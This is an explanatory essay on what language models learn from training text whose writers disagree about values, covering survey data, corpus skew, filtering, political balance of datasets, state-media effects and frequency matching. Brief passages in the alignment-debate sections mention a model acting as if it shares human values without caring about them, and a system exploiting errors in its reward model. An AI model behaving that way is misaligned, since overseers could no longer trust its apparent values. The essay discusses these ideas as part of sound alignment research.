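# What a language model learns from human text that disagrees about values

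## The claim that values are easy to learn from human text, and why disagreement tests it

A large language model is a computer program that learns to produce text by predicting text that people wrote. ChatGPT and Claude both run on such models. The training text includes much of what people have put online, such as sermons, court judgments, advice columns, novels and arguments between strangers, so it contains a great deal of moral opinion. Some researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people intend, think a model trained on so much writing about right and wrong should have little trouble learning what people value. But the people who wrote the text disagree with each other about values.

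People disagree about whether abortion is acceptable, and also about whether it is a moral issue at all. In the first half of 2025 the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, asked more than 30,000 people in 25 countries about the morality of nine behaviours, including abortion. According to Pew Research Center's *Americans especially likely to view fellow citizens as morally bad* (2026), 93% of adults in Indonesia called abortion morally unacceptable, as did 86% in Nigeria, 47% in the United States, 11% in France and 5% in Sweden. Religion explains less of this variation than one might expect. Nearly all Muslims in Indonesia called abortion morally unacceptable, compared with a third of Muslims in Israel, and so did most people with no religion in Brazil and South Africa. Respondents could also answer "Not a moral issue", and in most countries interviewers accepted "Depends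 on situation" from anyone who volunteered it, according to Pew Research Center's *Topline questionnaire* (2026).

If a model is trained on a wide range of text, that text will include all of these answers, many of them stated with great confidence, and will come from different decades. The share of Kenyans who told Pew that divorce was wrong fell from 59% in 2013 to 30% in 2025, while the share of Indians who said so rose from 53% to 65%. Older text remains after opinion shifts. Some questions divide people much less (at least half of adults in every country surveyed condemned extramarital affairs), and the values that matter most for avoiding catastrophe may be among them. But on many subjects there is no single answer to "what people value" for a model to learn.

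### How a language model gets its training

Pretraining comes first and uses by far the most text. The model receives a passage and assigns a probability to every possible next word or part of a word. An algorithm then adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, so that the word that came next would have received a higher probability. This process repeats across a huge corpus, and nobody has to label the passages as good or bad. Learning what bishops tend to think about abortion helps the model predict how a bishop's letter on the subject continues, and the same is true of clinics and their leaflets.

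A language model that has only been pretrained is called a base model. Given the opening of a document, it writes a continuation. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, points out in *Thoughts on "AI is easy to control" by Pope & Belrose* (2023) that such a model outputs exactly the text it predicts, and that its design has no separate place for preferences about that text.

Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers supply example answers and the model learns to imitate them. In preference training, people pick the better of two answers to the same request. The best-known version, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), uses these choices to train a second model, called a reward model, that gives any answer a single score. It then adjusts the assistant so that its answers score higher. Direct preference optimisation (DPO)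 adjusts the assistant directly from the choices, without a reward model. Byrnes describes the RLHF reward as an approximation of what human adults prefer. Human disagreement therefore enters training a second time, through the particular adults who chose between the answers.

Aydin, Cyron and colleagues (2025), in *From Model Training to Model Raising*, criticize developers for aligning a model with human values only after its core capabilities are in place. They argue that this makes models easy to misalign and leaves them without deep-rooted values, and they propose building alignment into development from the start. Those who think values are easy to learn from human text can reply that pretraining already does much of this alignment.

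### The argument from abundance

In 2024, the AI researcher Beren Millidge made the optimistic case that, as AI systems improve, their alignment will probably carry over to new situations further than their capabilities do, because judging is easier than acting. He was responding to the opposite thesis, which Nate Soares had helped make prominent in *A central AI alignment problem*.

Millidge starts from engineering practice. A reward model is often a small addition to a large network, sometimes a single layer on top of what the network already computes, and developers spend comparatively little effort on it. If such a small addition can tell good answers from bad ones, the large network presumably represents most of what the judgment needs. He also draws on theory. Checking a mathematical proof is generally far easier than finding one, and he expects a similar gap between recognising a good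 outcome and bringing it about. Young children know what they want, and notice when things go wrong, years before they can do much about either. Even among adults, he thinks, very few problems come from mistaking bad situations for good ones, and most come from being unsure what one wants or unable to get it. A judge can also be more cautious than an agent, which has to explore to get anything done. When in doubt about an outcome, a judge can mark it as bad and usually do fine.

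People discuss values constantly, so a model that learns to predict human text has ample material to learn them from. Millidge argues that values are also fairly simple compared with the skill of steering events in a messy world. On this view, a pretrained model needs almost no extra training to grasp them.

Most of this is plausible as an account of how easily a model could learn one standard, but it helps less when there are several. Proof-checking works because mathematicians agree on what counts as a proof, whereas a respondent in Lagos and one in Stockholm may each judge abortion in a second and reach opposite conclusions. The claim that people seldom mistake bad for good seems even weaker, since each side in a religious war thinks the other has made that mistake. The advice about caution is also hard to apply. If condemnation by a large group counts as grounds for doubt, a cautious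 judge would have to disapprove of contraception, which 48% of Indian adults called morally unacceptable in Pew Research Center's survey, even though many people would think it wrong to withhold contraception. Caution makes more sense for outcomes that nearly everyone dreads.

Millidge leaves open which values developers should instil, whether an aggregate of many people's preferences or a proposed set of "universal values". He also allows that a system could find and exploit errors in its reward model if developers let it optimise against that model directly.

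Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope had made a similar claim the year before in "AI is easy to control" (2023), an essay in which they estimated the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1%. *Some quick thoughts on "AI is easy to control"*, a critical reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes the relevant passage. Belrose and Pope argue that a society's values cannot be very complex because almost everyone in it shares and understands them. They contrast values, which children must be able to learn within a few years, with science, which can become too complex for any one person to understand because scientists divide the labour.

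The argument depends heavily on the words "in a society". A child mostly learns the values of the people around it, but a model is trained on text from many societies. Each society's morality could be simple enough for a seven-year-old to learn, even if those moralities contradict one another. This doesn't necessarily defeat the argument, because a model could learn several simple moralities and which people hold each one. But somebody would still have to choose among them.

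### Knowing what people value and acting on it

The most common objection to Belrose and Pope is about whether an AI would care about human values, not about human disagreement. In *Quick takes on "AI is easy to control"* (2023), Soares says nobody ever disputed that an AI would be able to work out what humans want. He thinks the hard part is getting it to care, which he does not expect to happen by default. The Effective Altruism Forum reply agrees, and adds that understanding human values makes it easier for a system to act as if it shares them. If this objection is right, good answers to ethical questions are weak evidence that a model shares human values, because a model that merely predicts those values would also give good answers.

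Pope replied in the comments that Soares had misread the essay, and that its claim was about the order in which a system learns things. Pope argued that human values are easy to internalise and to connect to decision-making, so on any natural path of growing ability a system becomes aligned before it becomes able to destroy civilisation. If true, this would answer Soares. But in the passages that the Forum reply quotes, Belrose and Pope cite current models' skill at morally evaluating complex actions, which is evidence that the models know human values, not that they have internalised them or connected them to decision-making.

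In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), Matthew Barnett distinguishes between understanding human values, specifying them and caring about them. A system could understand them while staying silent or lying. It specifies them if people can ask it about any outcome and get a usable verdict. Barnett concluded from GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, that specification was on the way to being solved, to about the level of an average human. He did not claim there that GPT-4 cared about human values. In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, he grants that GPT-4 might understand morality without caring about it, but finds this less plausible than the simpler explanation that alignment generalises well, much as one would expect in a person.

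Barnett's standard is reasonable for the cases he had in mind, such as whether to rescue someone's mother from a burning building by throwing her out of it. It doesn't work for abortion, because with 47% of Americans on one side, there is no average judgment to match. A model that agreed perfectly with one ordinary person could appall another.

The distinction between knowing values and adopting them barely applies to a base model. It will continue a pamphlet against abortion as readily as one for abortion rights, and neither continuation is *its* view. Adoption becomes a serious question once post-training has produced an assistant that answers in its own voice and acts on requests. Developers then need the assistant to behave well for the right reasons, as *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* puts it, because they cannot check every situation it will meet. Good behaviour in training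 does not show that its reasons are right. *You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) argues that two networks can perform equally well on the training data while computing their answers in essentially different ways, and so give different answers on new cases.

Disagreement widens the gap between knowing people's values and acting on them. A model with perfect knowledge of moral opinion would know that Indonesians and Swedes differ about abortion, but it could not act on both views at once.

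### How the text conflicts

The most obvious conflict is between groups, which can differ by sex or education as well as by country. In Greece, 40% of men called homosexuality morally unacceptable, twice the share of women, according to Pew Research Center. In Mexico, 70% of adults without a secondary education condemned marijuana use, compared with 39% of those with one. More text would let a model estimate these splits more accurately, but it would not remove them.

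Individual people also hold conflicting values. Soares wrote in a 2016 paper, which Barnett quotes, that human preferences are "complex, multi-faceted, and often contradictory". Someone may believe that lying is wrong and also that a guest should praise a bad dinner, and may appeal to whichever principle suits the occasion. Knowing who the writer is doesn't help predict which principle they will state, because the same person could state either.

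What people say about values also differs from what they do. Nine in ten Americans told Pew that extramarital affairs are wrong, yet novels, gossip columns and divorce proceedings are full of them. Belrose and Pope themselves observe, in a passage that Byrnes quotes, that most people absorb the values of their culture pretty well, but that many are selfish when they can get away with it. Human text contains both the stated norm and the practised one, often on the same page, and a model has to predict both.

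Writers also contradict each other about facts, and models cope with that reasonably well. But a false belief about how much weight a bridge can bear will conflict with the rest of engineering and, sooner or later, with how much the bridge actually bears. Moral claims face fewer such tests. A model could not measure or calculate whether the Kenyan majority of 2013 or that of 2025 was right about divorce.

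### What a model might end up with

A model that learns from text by people who disagree about values might arrive at a coherent set of values, an average of the views in the text, a collection of personas (characters or kinds of speaker, each with its own values), or whichever values dominate the data. Suppose that 60% of the passages about some practice condemn it and 40% accept it. Someone asks the model a hundred times whether the practice is acceptable, first with no clue about who is speaking and then with one. A model that had learned an average could give a lukewarm verdict, or it could match the frequencies in the text, condemning the practice in about 60% of its answers and accepting it in about 40%.

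| What the model has learned | 100 answers without a clue | 100 answers with a clue |
|---|---|---|
| A coherent set of values | Nearly all the same, on either side | No real change |
| An average, as a compromise | Nearly all lukewarm | Still lukewarm |
| An average, as frequency matching | About 60 condemn, 40 accept | Still about 60 and 40 |
| A collection of personas | Perhaps also 60 and 40 | A swing towards that speaker's views |
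| The dominant values | Nearly all condemn | Still nearly all condemn |

The clue to the user's background has to be incidental. Any model trained on enough text can report what a Nigerian bishop thinks of abortion when asked, but this shows only that it knows the bishop's view. It is more revealing if two users ask what is right and the model answers them differently because one happens to mention a parish in Lagos and the other a flat in Stockholm.

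An experimenter needs many questions to tell coherent values from dominant ones, since a coherent set may agree with the majority on any single question. Some of the questions need to be ones that the text hardly discusses. A model with coherent values would apply the same principles to the unfamiliar cases, and its answers would stay consistent even on subjects where majority opinion is inconsistent. A model that had learned the dominant values would repeat the majority's inconsistencies. It would also switch sides if developers retrained it from scratch on the same arguments with the proportions reversed.

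A model may express values differently at different stages of training. A base model could behave as a collection of personas, while the assistant built from it could express whatever values its raters happened to favour. The same assistant might also take a firm position on extramarital affairs and a weak one on gambling.

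## Whose views the training text contains

People count in a training corpus in proportion to how much they have written, how much of it went online, and how much of that a developer collected and kept, whereas an opinion survey counts each respondent once. A retired teacher who posts every day may contribute thousands of pages, while her neighbour who never posts contributes nothing. Corpus skew is the gap between the views in the training text and the views people hold. It matters most if a model ends up with whichever values dominate its data, because the majority view in the text could be a minority view among people.

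### Who writes, and in what language

People have to be online to add to the web. OBDILCI (2022), a research group that studies the languages of the internet, estimated that 93% of Japanese speakers were online but only 41% of Hindi speakers. *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (Wilson, Mair and colleagues, 2026) compares languages' shares of speakers with their shares of data. English has 18% of the world's speakers but accounts for 42% of the pages in Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers use, and 57% of the volume of text datasets on Hugging Face, a site where developers share data and models. Chinese, Arabic and Spanish have much smaller shares of the text than of the world's speakers.

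Estimates of how much of the web is in English depend on what is counted. In August 2026, 49.5% of websites were in English, according to W3Techs' *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* (2026). In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) estimated that, of the pages in Common Crawl that month with enough text to analyse, 35.9% were only in English, 25.0% mixed English with another language, and 37.3% had no English. OBDILCI estimated in 2022 that English made up about 20% of web content, slightly less than Chinese. If that estimate is roughly right, most of the tilt towards English comes from what crawlers collect rather than what people write.

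The foundation that runs Common Crawl has been trying to collect more non-English pages. Thom Vaughan, one of its engineers, reports that volunteers have contributed more than 4,700 non-English web addresses for its crawler to start from. Each address can lead to many more pages, but 4,700 is a small number compared with the 2.16 billion pages in the October 2026 crawl alone (Common Crawl, 2026).

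All these figures describe public data. Few developers disclose which languages their models learned from, so *Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development* (2026) estimates the mix by having each model generate 100,000 passages and counting how many are in each language.

The language of a text is also an imperfect guide to its writer's values. People write in English in Nigeria as well as the United States, and Nigerians are far more likely than Americans to condemn abortion. But Nigerians who publish online probably have more schooling than those who don't, and people with more schooling can hold different moral views, as Pew found on marijuana in Mexico. A corpus that represented every country in proportion to its population could therefore still misrepresent opinion within each one.

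### What people leave unsaid

People rarely write down what everybody already knows, such as that bananas are yellow, and they dwell on what is unusual. Researchers call this reporting bias. *The World of an Octopus* (2021) explains it by the philosopher Paul Grice's maxim of quantity, that speakers should give as much information as the listener needs and no more. The paper compared the colours that text attributes to objects with the colours that people named when asked. On most measures, text matched people's answers less well for objects with one typical colour than for objects that come in several colours.

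People probably write less about the values they share than about those they dispute. Newspapers print many columns about abortion and none arguing that it is wrong to push strangers under trains, so text can make people seem more divided than they are. It can also make them seem worse than they are, since a local paper reports the cashier who stole and ignores the hundreds who didn't. That report would mislead a reader about how often people steal, but not about whether they approve of stealing, because it will usually treat the theft as wrong. Some writing does state shared values explicitly, including criminal codes, school rules and books for small children.

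Models may be able to correct for some of this. In *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022) asked large models, including GPT-3, for the typical colours of objects, and concluded that very large models can overcome certain kinds of reporting bias. *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022) is more cautious, and adds that humans have the same problem. Blind people's beliefs about the colours of animals fit the incomplete information in what sighted people say. This research is about colours and everyday events, so applying it to morality is only an analogy. If the analogy holds, text most understates the values that nearly everyone shares.

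### What crawlers collect

*Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) points out that Common Crawl leaves out pages that require a login, and therefore much of social media. Advice on raising children can enter the archive from a public blog but not from a closed parents' group. Most of the archive's pages come from sites that aren't famous. Visokay and colleagues ranked domains by how many others link to them, giving more weight to links from well-connected domains, and found that the least connected 99% held about 70% of the pages. Their examples include a Swedish rabbit breeder, a dog-walking service in Louisville and a German hair salon. Such pages must express some values, at least about animals and customers, but most of them don't argue for any.

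Site owners can also ask crawlers to stay away by listing them in a file called robots.txt, though compliance is voluntary. Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao (2025), in *Is Misinformation More Open?*, checked these files on several thousand news sites that a media-rating organisation had judged either reputable or unreliable. Among sites that had such a file, 60.0% of the reputable ones asked at least one AI crawler to stay away, compared with 9.1% of the misinformation sites. In September 2023, the figure for reputable sites was 23%. If crawlers obey, newly collected text about current events will contain less professional journalism and a larger share from outlets with low standards of accuracy.

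The loss may be smaller than these percentages suggest. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025) examined FineWeb-Edu, a large collection of web text selected for educational quality. By August 2025, sites had blocked Common Crawl from the pages that supplied more than 20% of the text collected before 2024. Even so, the share of newly crawled text that met the collection's standard rose from 8.3% before 2022 to 9.7% afterwards. But that standard measures how educational a page is, so the mix of opinions could change without affecting the share.

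### What quality filters keep

Developers discard most of the web pages they crawl. A common method is to train a small model on examples of good writing, often from Wikipedia, and keep only the pages it scores highly. Wikipedia therefore has an influence out of proportion to its size. The Wikipedia release that *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?* (2026) examined has about 4.3 billion tokens (words or parts of words), compared with 156 billion in C4, a cleaned version of Common Crawl.

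These filters select for writing style as well as knowledge. In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) rewrote documents in the style of Wikipedia and ran them through the FineWeb-Edu filter. The filter reversed its decision on about 7% of them, letting in text it would otherwise have excluded. A moral argument may therefore pass the filter when written in an encyclopaedic tone but be excluded when written in the language of a church newsletter.

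Style varies with class, place and ethnicity. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) cites research by Gururangan and colleagues showing that filters modelled on Wikipedia and similar sources favour text from wealthy, educated and urban areas. *Data Caricatures* (2025) found more African American Language in the unfiltered part of C4. *AboutMe* (2024) found that filters meant to keep English text overlook English from parts of the world where it is not the main language, especially Asia, even after allowing for a page's length and topic. This makes an English corpus more British and American than it would otherwise be.

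None of these studies measured moral opinions before and after filtering. The filters probably shift the mix towards the values of educated city-dwellers, but the size of the shift is unknown. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (2025) found that the filters leave most toxic text in place, so they don't simply select for decency.

### Copies and machine-written text

A view gains weight in the training text when people repeat it. Developers remove many exact and near-exact copies, but if fifty sites each reword a press release, it may still count fifty times.

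Visokay and colleagues estimate that in August 2026 about 24% of the pages in Common Crawl contained text that AI had written or edited, up from almost none before 2022. They corrected for AI detectors missing some machine text and flagging some human writing. The share was higher on pages only in English (32.8%), the language that already dominates the web, than on pages with no English (17.0%). It was also much higher on .com domains (29.5%) than on American government ones (5.8%).

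An AI-edited page can still express its human author's opinion. But if an AI assistant supplied the argument as well as the wording, a model trained on the page learns partly from the assistant's values. Developers also deliberately generate training text with AI. Wilson and colleagues note that AI models generated about 40% of the text used to pretrain Phi-4, a Microsoft model. A survey of human opinion would not show what mix of values to expect in that text.

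### The political balance of six training datasets

In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) measured the political content that remains after this collecting and filtering. They chose three model families, OLMo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia, whose pretraining data is public and does not overlap. For OLMo 3, they could also examine the SFT and DPO post-training data.

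They drew random samples of 500,000 documents from Dolma 3, the largest corpus, and 200,000 from each of the others, except the DPO dataset, which they processed in full (about 255,000 documents). They left out collections of code and mathematics, and any text not in English. Two language models then labelled each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. The neutral category covers both centrist politics and non-political subjects, such as recipes or football.

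| Dataset | Used for | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Left-to-right ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | Pretraining OLMo 3 | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| Dolmino 3 | Last part of pretraining OLMo 3 | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| RefinedWeb | Pretraining Falcon 2 | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| The Pile | Pretraining Pythia | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
| SFT data | Fine-tuning OLMo 3 | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 |
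| DPO data | Preference training of OLMo 3 | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 |

Left-leaning documents outnumber right-leaning ones in every dataset. The post-training data has less political text than the pretraining data (2.46% on average against 5.4%), but the imbalance there is much greater. The kind of text involved may partly explain this. One of the common topics in the SFT data has keywords such as "stereotypes", "harmful", "respect" and "assistant". The study treats support for gender equality and minority protections as a left-wing position, so an assistant's polite refusal to write a sexist joke could easily count as left-leaning.

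Ceron and colleagues then looked at eight policy issues: environmental protection, social welfare, civil rights and minority protections (which they call "liberal society"), free markets, foreign policy, public spending, migration, and law and order. For each issue they calculated (S − O)/(S + O), where S is the number of documents in support and O is the number opposed. The score runs from −1, where every document with a position is opposed, to 1, where every one is in favour. In RefinedWeb, for example, 839 documents supported more environmental protection and 217 opposed it, which gives 0.59. For restricting migration, 234 documents were in support and 280 were opposed, which gives −0.09. The leftward tilt therefore varies by issue, and is strong on environmental protection but barely visible on migration.

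The models' scores, for comparison with those of their training data, came from their answers to 239 statements from European voting-advice websites, such as a proposal for free childcare. Each model answered 72 versions of each statement 30 times, giving 2,160 answers per statement. Across the eight issues, the models' scores closely followed those of their training data, with an average correlation of 0.88, where 1 would be a perfect match. The correlation was above 0.9 for the OLMo 3 base model and 0.96 after supervised fine-tuning. For Pythia, which gave many unusable answers, it was 0.66 and not statistically significant.

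The agreement is impressive, but each correlation rests on only eight points, and the 95% confidence interval for Falcon 2 runs from 0.46 to 0.98. It is also hard to attribute a model's views to its own corpus in particular, because the four pretraining corpora are so similar (their average correlation is 0.96) that Falcon 2 would probably match Pythia's data about as well as its own. Ceron and colleagues acknowledge that a correlation doesn't show that changing the data would change the model.

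The classifiers found 75% of the right-leaning articles in a news test set but only 59% of the left-leaning ones, so the true imbalance may be larger than the table shows. In a second check, based on the leanings of the news outlets that documents came from, left-leaning outlets supplied 80% to 86% of the matched documents. This confirmation is limited because 74 of the 94 outlets listed counted as left-leaning, and the check included only documents that the classifiers had already labelled left or right.

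Measuring whether a corpus is skewed requires comparing its ratio of left to right with what people think, and the result depends on which people. The labelling instructions defined left and right by the positions of the American parties, the voting statements were European, and all the text was in English. A corpus that leans left of American voters might be close to the centre of opinion in Sweden and well to the left of opinion in Indonesia on questions such as abortion.

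### When a government controls the text

Experiments, unlike correlations, can show whether adding text changes a model's answers. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) includes one such experiment among its six studies of state-controlled media, five of which are on China.

Researchers compared the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open training dataset that draws on Common Crawl, with about 530,000 newspaper articles that followed scripts from China's central government and nearly 200,000 articles from an app that teaches the thought of Xi Jinping. More than 3.1 million CulturaX documents, or 1.64% of the total, shared long passages with these articles. That is about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned particular political leaders or institutions, about 3% to 24% matched. Only 12%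 of the matching documents came from known government or news domains. The rest had been copied around the web, so a developer who blocked official sites would miss most of them. Commercial models had apparently been trained on this material as well, since they could complete between 3% and almost 10% of distinctive state-media phrases from the first ten words.

Waight and colleagues continued pretraining Llama 2, an open model with little Chinese training data, on one of three sets of Chinese documents: scripted news, unscripted news from state-controlled media on the same topics and dates, or a random sample of other Chinese web text. All three made its answers in Chinese more favourable to the Chinese government, but scripted news had the strongest effect. After only 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave a more favourable answer than the original almost 80% of the time. When asked whether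 China was an autocracy, the original model answered yes, but after training on 64,000 scripted articles it answered that China was a democracy.

The content of pretraining text can change a model's political answers, at least in a small model trained on little other text in the language. The effect might be weaker in a model trained on far more Chinese text to offset the scripts. As expected, commercial models give more favourable answers about China's government in Chinese than in English. Across 37 countries, models also tended to answer more favourably about the government in the local language where the press was less free. These comparisons are correlational, and they are hard to improve on because developers are secretive about their data.

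Censorship changes the mix of views in training text by removing dissenting ones, even when nobody repeats official talking points. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a report on a multilingual model, makes this argument about Russian text on subjects such as gay rights and the war in Ukraine. Russian law suppresses dissent on these subjects, so the surviving text can suggest a consensus that may not exist. The model's developers therefore filtered Russian pages on such topics. This keeps out state propaganda, but it also removes the views of Russians who sincerely agree with their government, and developers can't tell from a web crawl how many do.

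## What next-word prediction learns from contradictory text

Pretraining fits a single set of weights to the whole corpus, including passages that contradict each other. What the model learns from those passages depends on how the training algorithm scores its predictions.

### Why the best prediction copies the frequencies

Each time the model predicts a word, the algorithm takes the probability that the model gave to the word that actually came next, and charges a penalty equal to minus the natural logarithm of that probability. The penalty is zero if the model was certain of the right word, and it grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. Researchers call the average penalty the cross-entropy loss. If p(x) is the share of cases in which word x comes next, and q(x) is the probability that the model gives it, the loss is

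H(p, q) = −Σ p(x) ln q(x)

where the sum runs over all possible next words. The unit is the nat, because the logarithm is a natural one.

Suppose a corpus contains many instances of a question about whether some practice is acceptable. 70% of the answers are yes and 30% are no, and nothing in the surrounding text hints at who is writing. If the model assigns probability q to "yes", its average loss is −0.7 ln q − 0.3 ln(1 − q).

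| Probability given to "yes" | Penalty when the writer says yes | Penalty when the writer says no | Average loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 0.70 | 0.357 | 1.204 | 0.611 |
| 0.90 | 0.105 | 2.303 | 0.765 |
| 0.99 | 0.010 | 4.605 | 1.389 |

The loss is lowest where its slope, −0.7/q + 0.3/(1 − q), equals zero, which happens at q = 0.7. By the same reasoning, for any split and any number of answers, a model minimises its loss by giving each answer a probability equal to its share of the text, which is called frequency matching. With the 70/30 split, a model that gave the majority answer a probability of 99% would have more than twice the minimum loss, because its loss on every "no" would be so large.

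The remaining 0.611 nats come from disagreement among the writers. More training on the same text can't remove them, although information about who is speaking could. If nobody in the corpus calls the practice a grey area, any probability the model gives to that reply raises its loss. Pretraining therefore favours giving each side's answer as often as it appears in the corpus over giving a compromise. As a result, the model also reproduces any skew in the corpus.

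Real models only approximate this minimum, but base models seem to come fairly close. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) sampled many answers to each of a large set of factual and mathematical questions from models with 0.5 billion to about 70 billion parameters. When a base model answered directly and gave the same answer 70% of the time, that answer tended to be right about 70% of the time. Nakkiran and colleagues argue that this happens because pretraining shouldn't miss easy ways to reduce the loss. A model that was 70% confident on questions where it was right only 60% of the time could reduce its loss just by lowering its confidence. Their tests used questions with correct answers, so they support frequency matching on moral questions only indirectly. The match between confidence and accuracy also became unreliable after post-training.

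Ceron and colleagues found a correlation between the political balance of corpora and the answers of models. Frequency matching would produce this correlation, but the correlation would be just as high if every model exaggerated the majority in its corpus to the same degree.

### How sampling can turn a majority into unanimity

A model picks each word at random according to its probabilities, and a setting called temperature changes those probabilities. According to *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026), a temperature of T is equivalent to raising each probability to the power 1/T and then rescaling so that they sum to 1. At T = 1 nothing changes, and about 70 in every 100 answers are yes. At T = 0.5 the probabilities are squared, so 0.7 and 0.3 become 0.49 and 0.09, and "yes" gets 0.49/0.58, or about 84%. At T = 0.25 it gets about 97%. At T = 0 the model always picks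 the most likely word, so every answer is yes and the 30% of writers who disagreed have no effect on the output. Someone who saw only these answers couldn't tell whether the writers had split 51 to 49 or agreed completely.

At T = 0, the model can even express the minority's view, because always choosing the most likely next word does not guarantee the most likely whole answer. A group that uses the same words has an advantage over a larger group whose wording varies. Suppose the 70% who approve begin their replies in four equally common ways, such as "Yes" and "Of course", while the 30% who disapprove all begin with "No". Each approving opening then has a probability of 17.5%, so the model begins with "No" every time.

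Temperature probably matters less for recent assistants than for older ones. Google Cloud's *Gemini 3 prompting guide* strongly recommends leaving it at 1.0, and OpenRouter, a service that connects developers to many companies' models, reports that the setting has no effect on Claude Opus 4.7. But a temperature of 1 gives a 70/30 split only if the model's probabilities are still 70% and 30%, and post-training can narrow that distribution.

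Survey simulations suggest that this has happened. In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6-sol answered a survey as 640 different people, and its results differed from the human population's by an average of 31 percentage points at both temperature 0 and temperature 1. *Can Open-Weight Large Language Models (LLMs) Simulate Human Survey Populations?* (2026) measured the variety of answers on a five-point scale, from 0 bits if every answer is the same to 2.32 bits if all five are equally common. Real people scored 2.20. Models with no description of a respondent to imitate scored 1.24, and raising the temperature never brought them up to the human score. *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026) found that lower temperatures made predictions of human survey answers less accurate with every prompting method tested.

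### Whether training favours the better of two answers

There is some reason to hope that pretraining, unlike frequency matching, takes account of whether an answer is good. Correct answers to many different problems follow from the same few rules, so a model that learns the rules can predict all of them, whereas it would have to memorise careless mistakes one at a time.

Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained small models from scratch on 5,000 mathematics problems that each appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. In one version of the corpus, the wrong solutions contained random errors. For example, 3(2x + 5) − 4x simplifies to 2x + 15, and a random error might turn this into 2x + 11. In another version, all the wrong solutions to a given type of problem followed the same false rule. One such rule was to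 multiply only the first term in a bracket, which would give 2x + 5 in the same example.

It is easy to mistake frequency matching for a preference for the truth. Suppose a random error could take any of twelve forms. A model that merely matched frequencies would give 50% to the correct solution and about 4% to each wrong one, so the correct solution would win every comparison with a single rival. Krestnikov therefore added up the probabilities of all the wrong solutions that the error generator could have produced, and calculated the correct solution's share of the total:

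share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + Σ P(wrong))

A model that matches frequencies scores exactly 50% on this measure, however many forms the errors take.

Against random errors, the correct solution's share was 59.0% in a model with 86 million parameters, and 59.4% on a separately built corpus. This preference is real but modest. The usual method of comparing pairs would have exaggerated it, because the correct solution ranked higher in 87.4% of pairs. On the main corpus, the correct solution's share was below 50% in smaller models, partly because they spread probability over wrong solutions that never appeared in training.

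Krestnikov found that models of every size showed no preference for correct solutions over ones that followed a consistent false rule. They gave the correct solution a higher probability in 43.5% to 48.8% of pairs, falling below half mostly because the wrong solutions were slightly shorter, which makes a string more probable. The more common answer had a clear advantage. The smallest model favoured the false solution in 72% of pairs when 60% of the training solutions followed the false rule, and in 90% when 80% did. Models trained on a mixture of real Wikipedia paragraphs and ones with consistent substitutions, such as Japan for France and Tokyo for Paris, also showed no preference for the truth, favouring the true version in 46% to 49% of pairs.

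Krestnikov had expected compression to explain the difference between random and consistent errors. Minimising cross-entropy is equivalent to finding the shortest code for the training text, and a false rule takes less space to store than thousands of unrelated mistakes. If compression were responsible, the correct solution should gain ground as the false system became more complicated. Two experiments were meant to show this, and both failed:

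- **Several false rules at once.** Krestnikov assigned each problem one of several false rules at random. With two rules instead of one, the correct solution won 79% of pairs instead of 47%, and the first version of the paper treated this as its main evidence. But the correct solution's share of the total probability stayed at about 48%. The second rule had only divided the probability of the wrong solutions between more forms.
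- **One false rule of increasing length.** This rule added a number from a stored table to the result of a multiplication, and the table grew from 1 entry to 64. In the 86-million-parameter model, the correct solution's share fell from 55.6% to 51.3% when it should have risen.

Krestnikov withdrew the claim that models favour the truth more strongly as falsehoods become more complicated. The version with one table entry is a perfectly consistent false rule, but the correct solution still had an advantage over it. Krestnikov has no explanation for this, so it would be too strong to say that models learn every consistent falsehood as readily as the truth.

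Predictability seems to matter more than length. In models with 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters, the correct solution's share was about 55% to 57% when the corpus picked its wrong answers at random. The share fell to 43% to 45% when a digit in the problem determined which wrong answer appeared, so a model could learn to predict it. The wrong answer still had a lower probability than the correct one, so the models may just have been less sure of the arithmetic.

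### Rival moralities as consistent rules

Moral disagreement looks much more like Krestnikov's consistent rules than like the random errors. Someone who condemns abortion because they believe life begins at conception will probably object to discarding embryos too, and millions of other people give the same reason in similar words. Williams, Weeber and colleagues (2026) stress in *Beyond Marginal Distributions* that people's answers to one value question are related to their answers to others, and that the main theories of cultural values are built on these patterns. If the analogy with mathematics holds, pretraining does not favor the better of two well-developed moralities, and the probability each gets depends on its share of the text.

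Real moralities are messier than a rule about brackets. People make exceptions for their friends, forget what they said last week and apply their principles carelessly. Some of this inconsistency probably resembles random error, and pretraining might filter out a little of it. The model would then learn a somewhat more consistent version of each morality than its followers practise, without favouring one over another.

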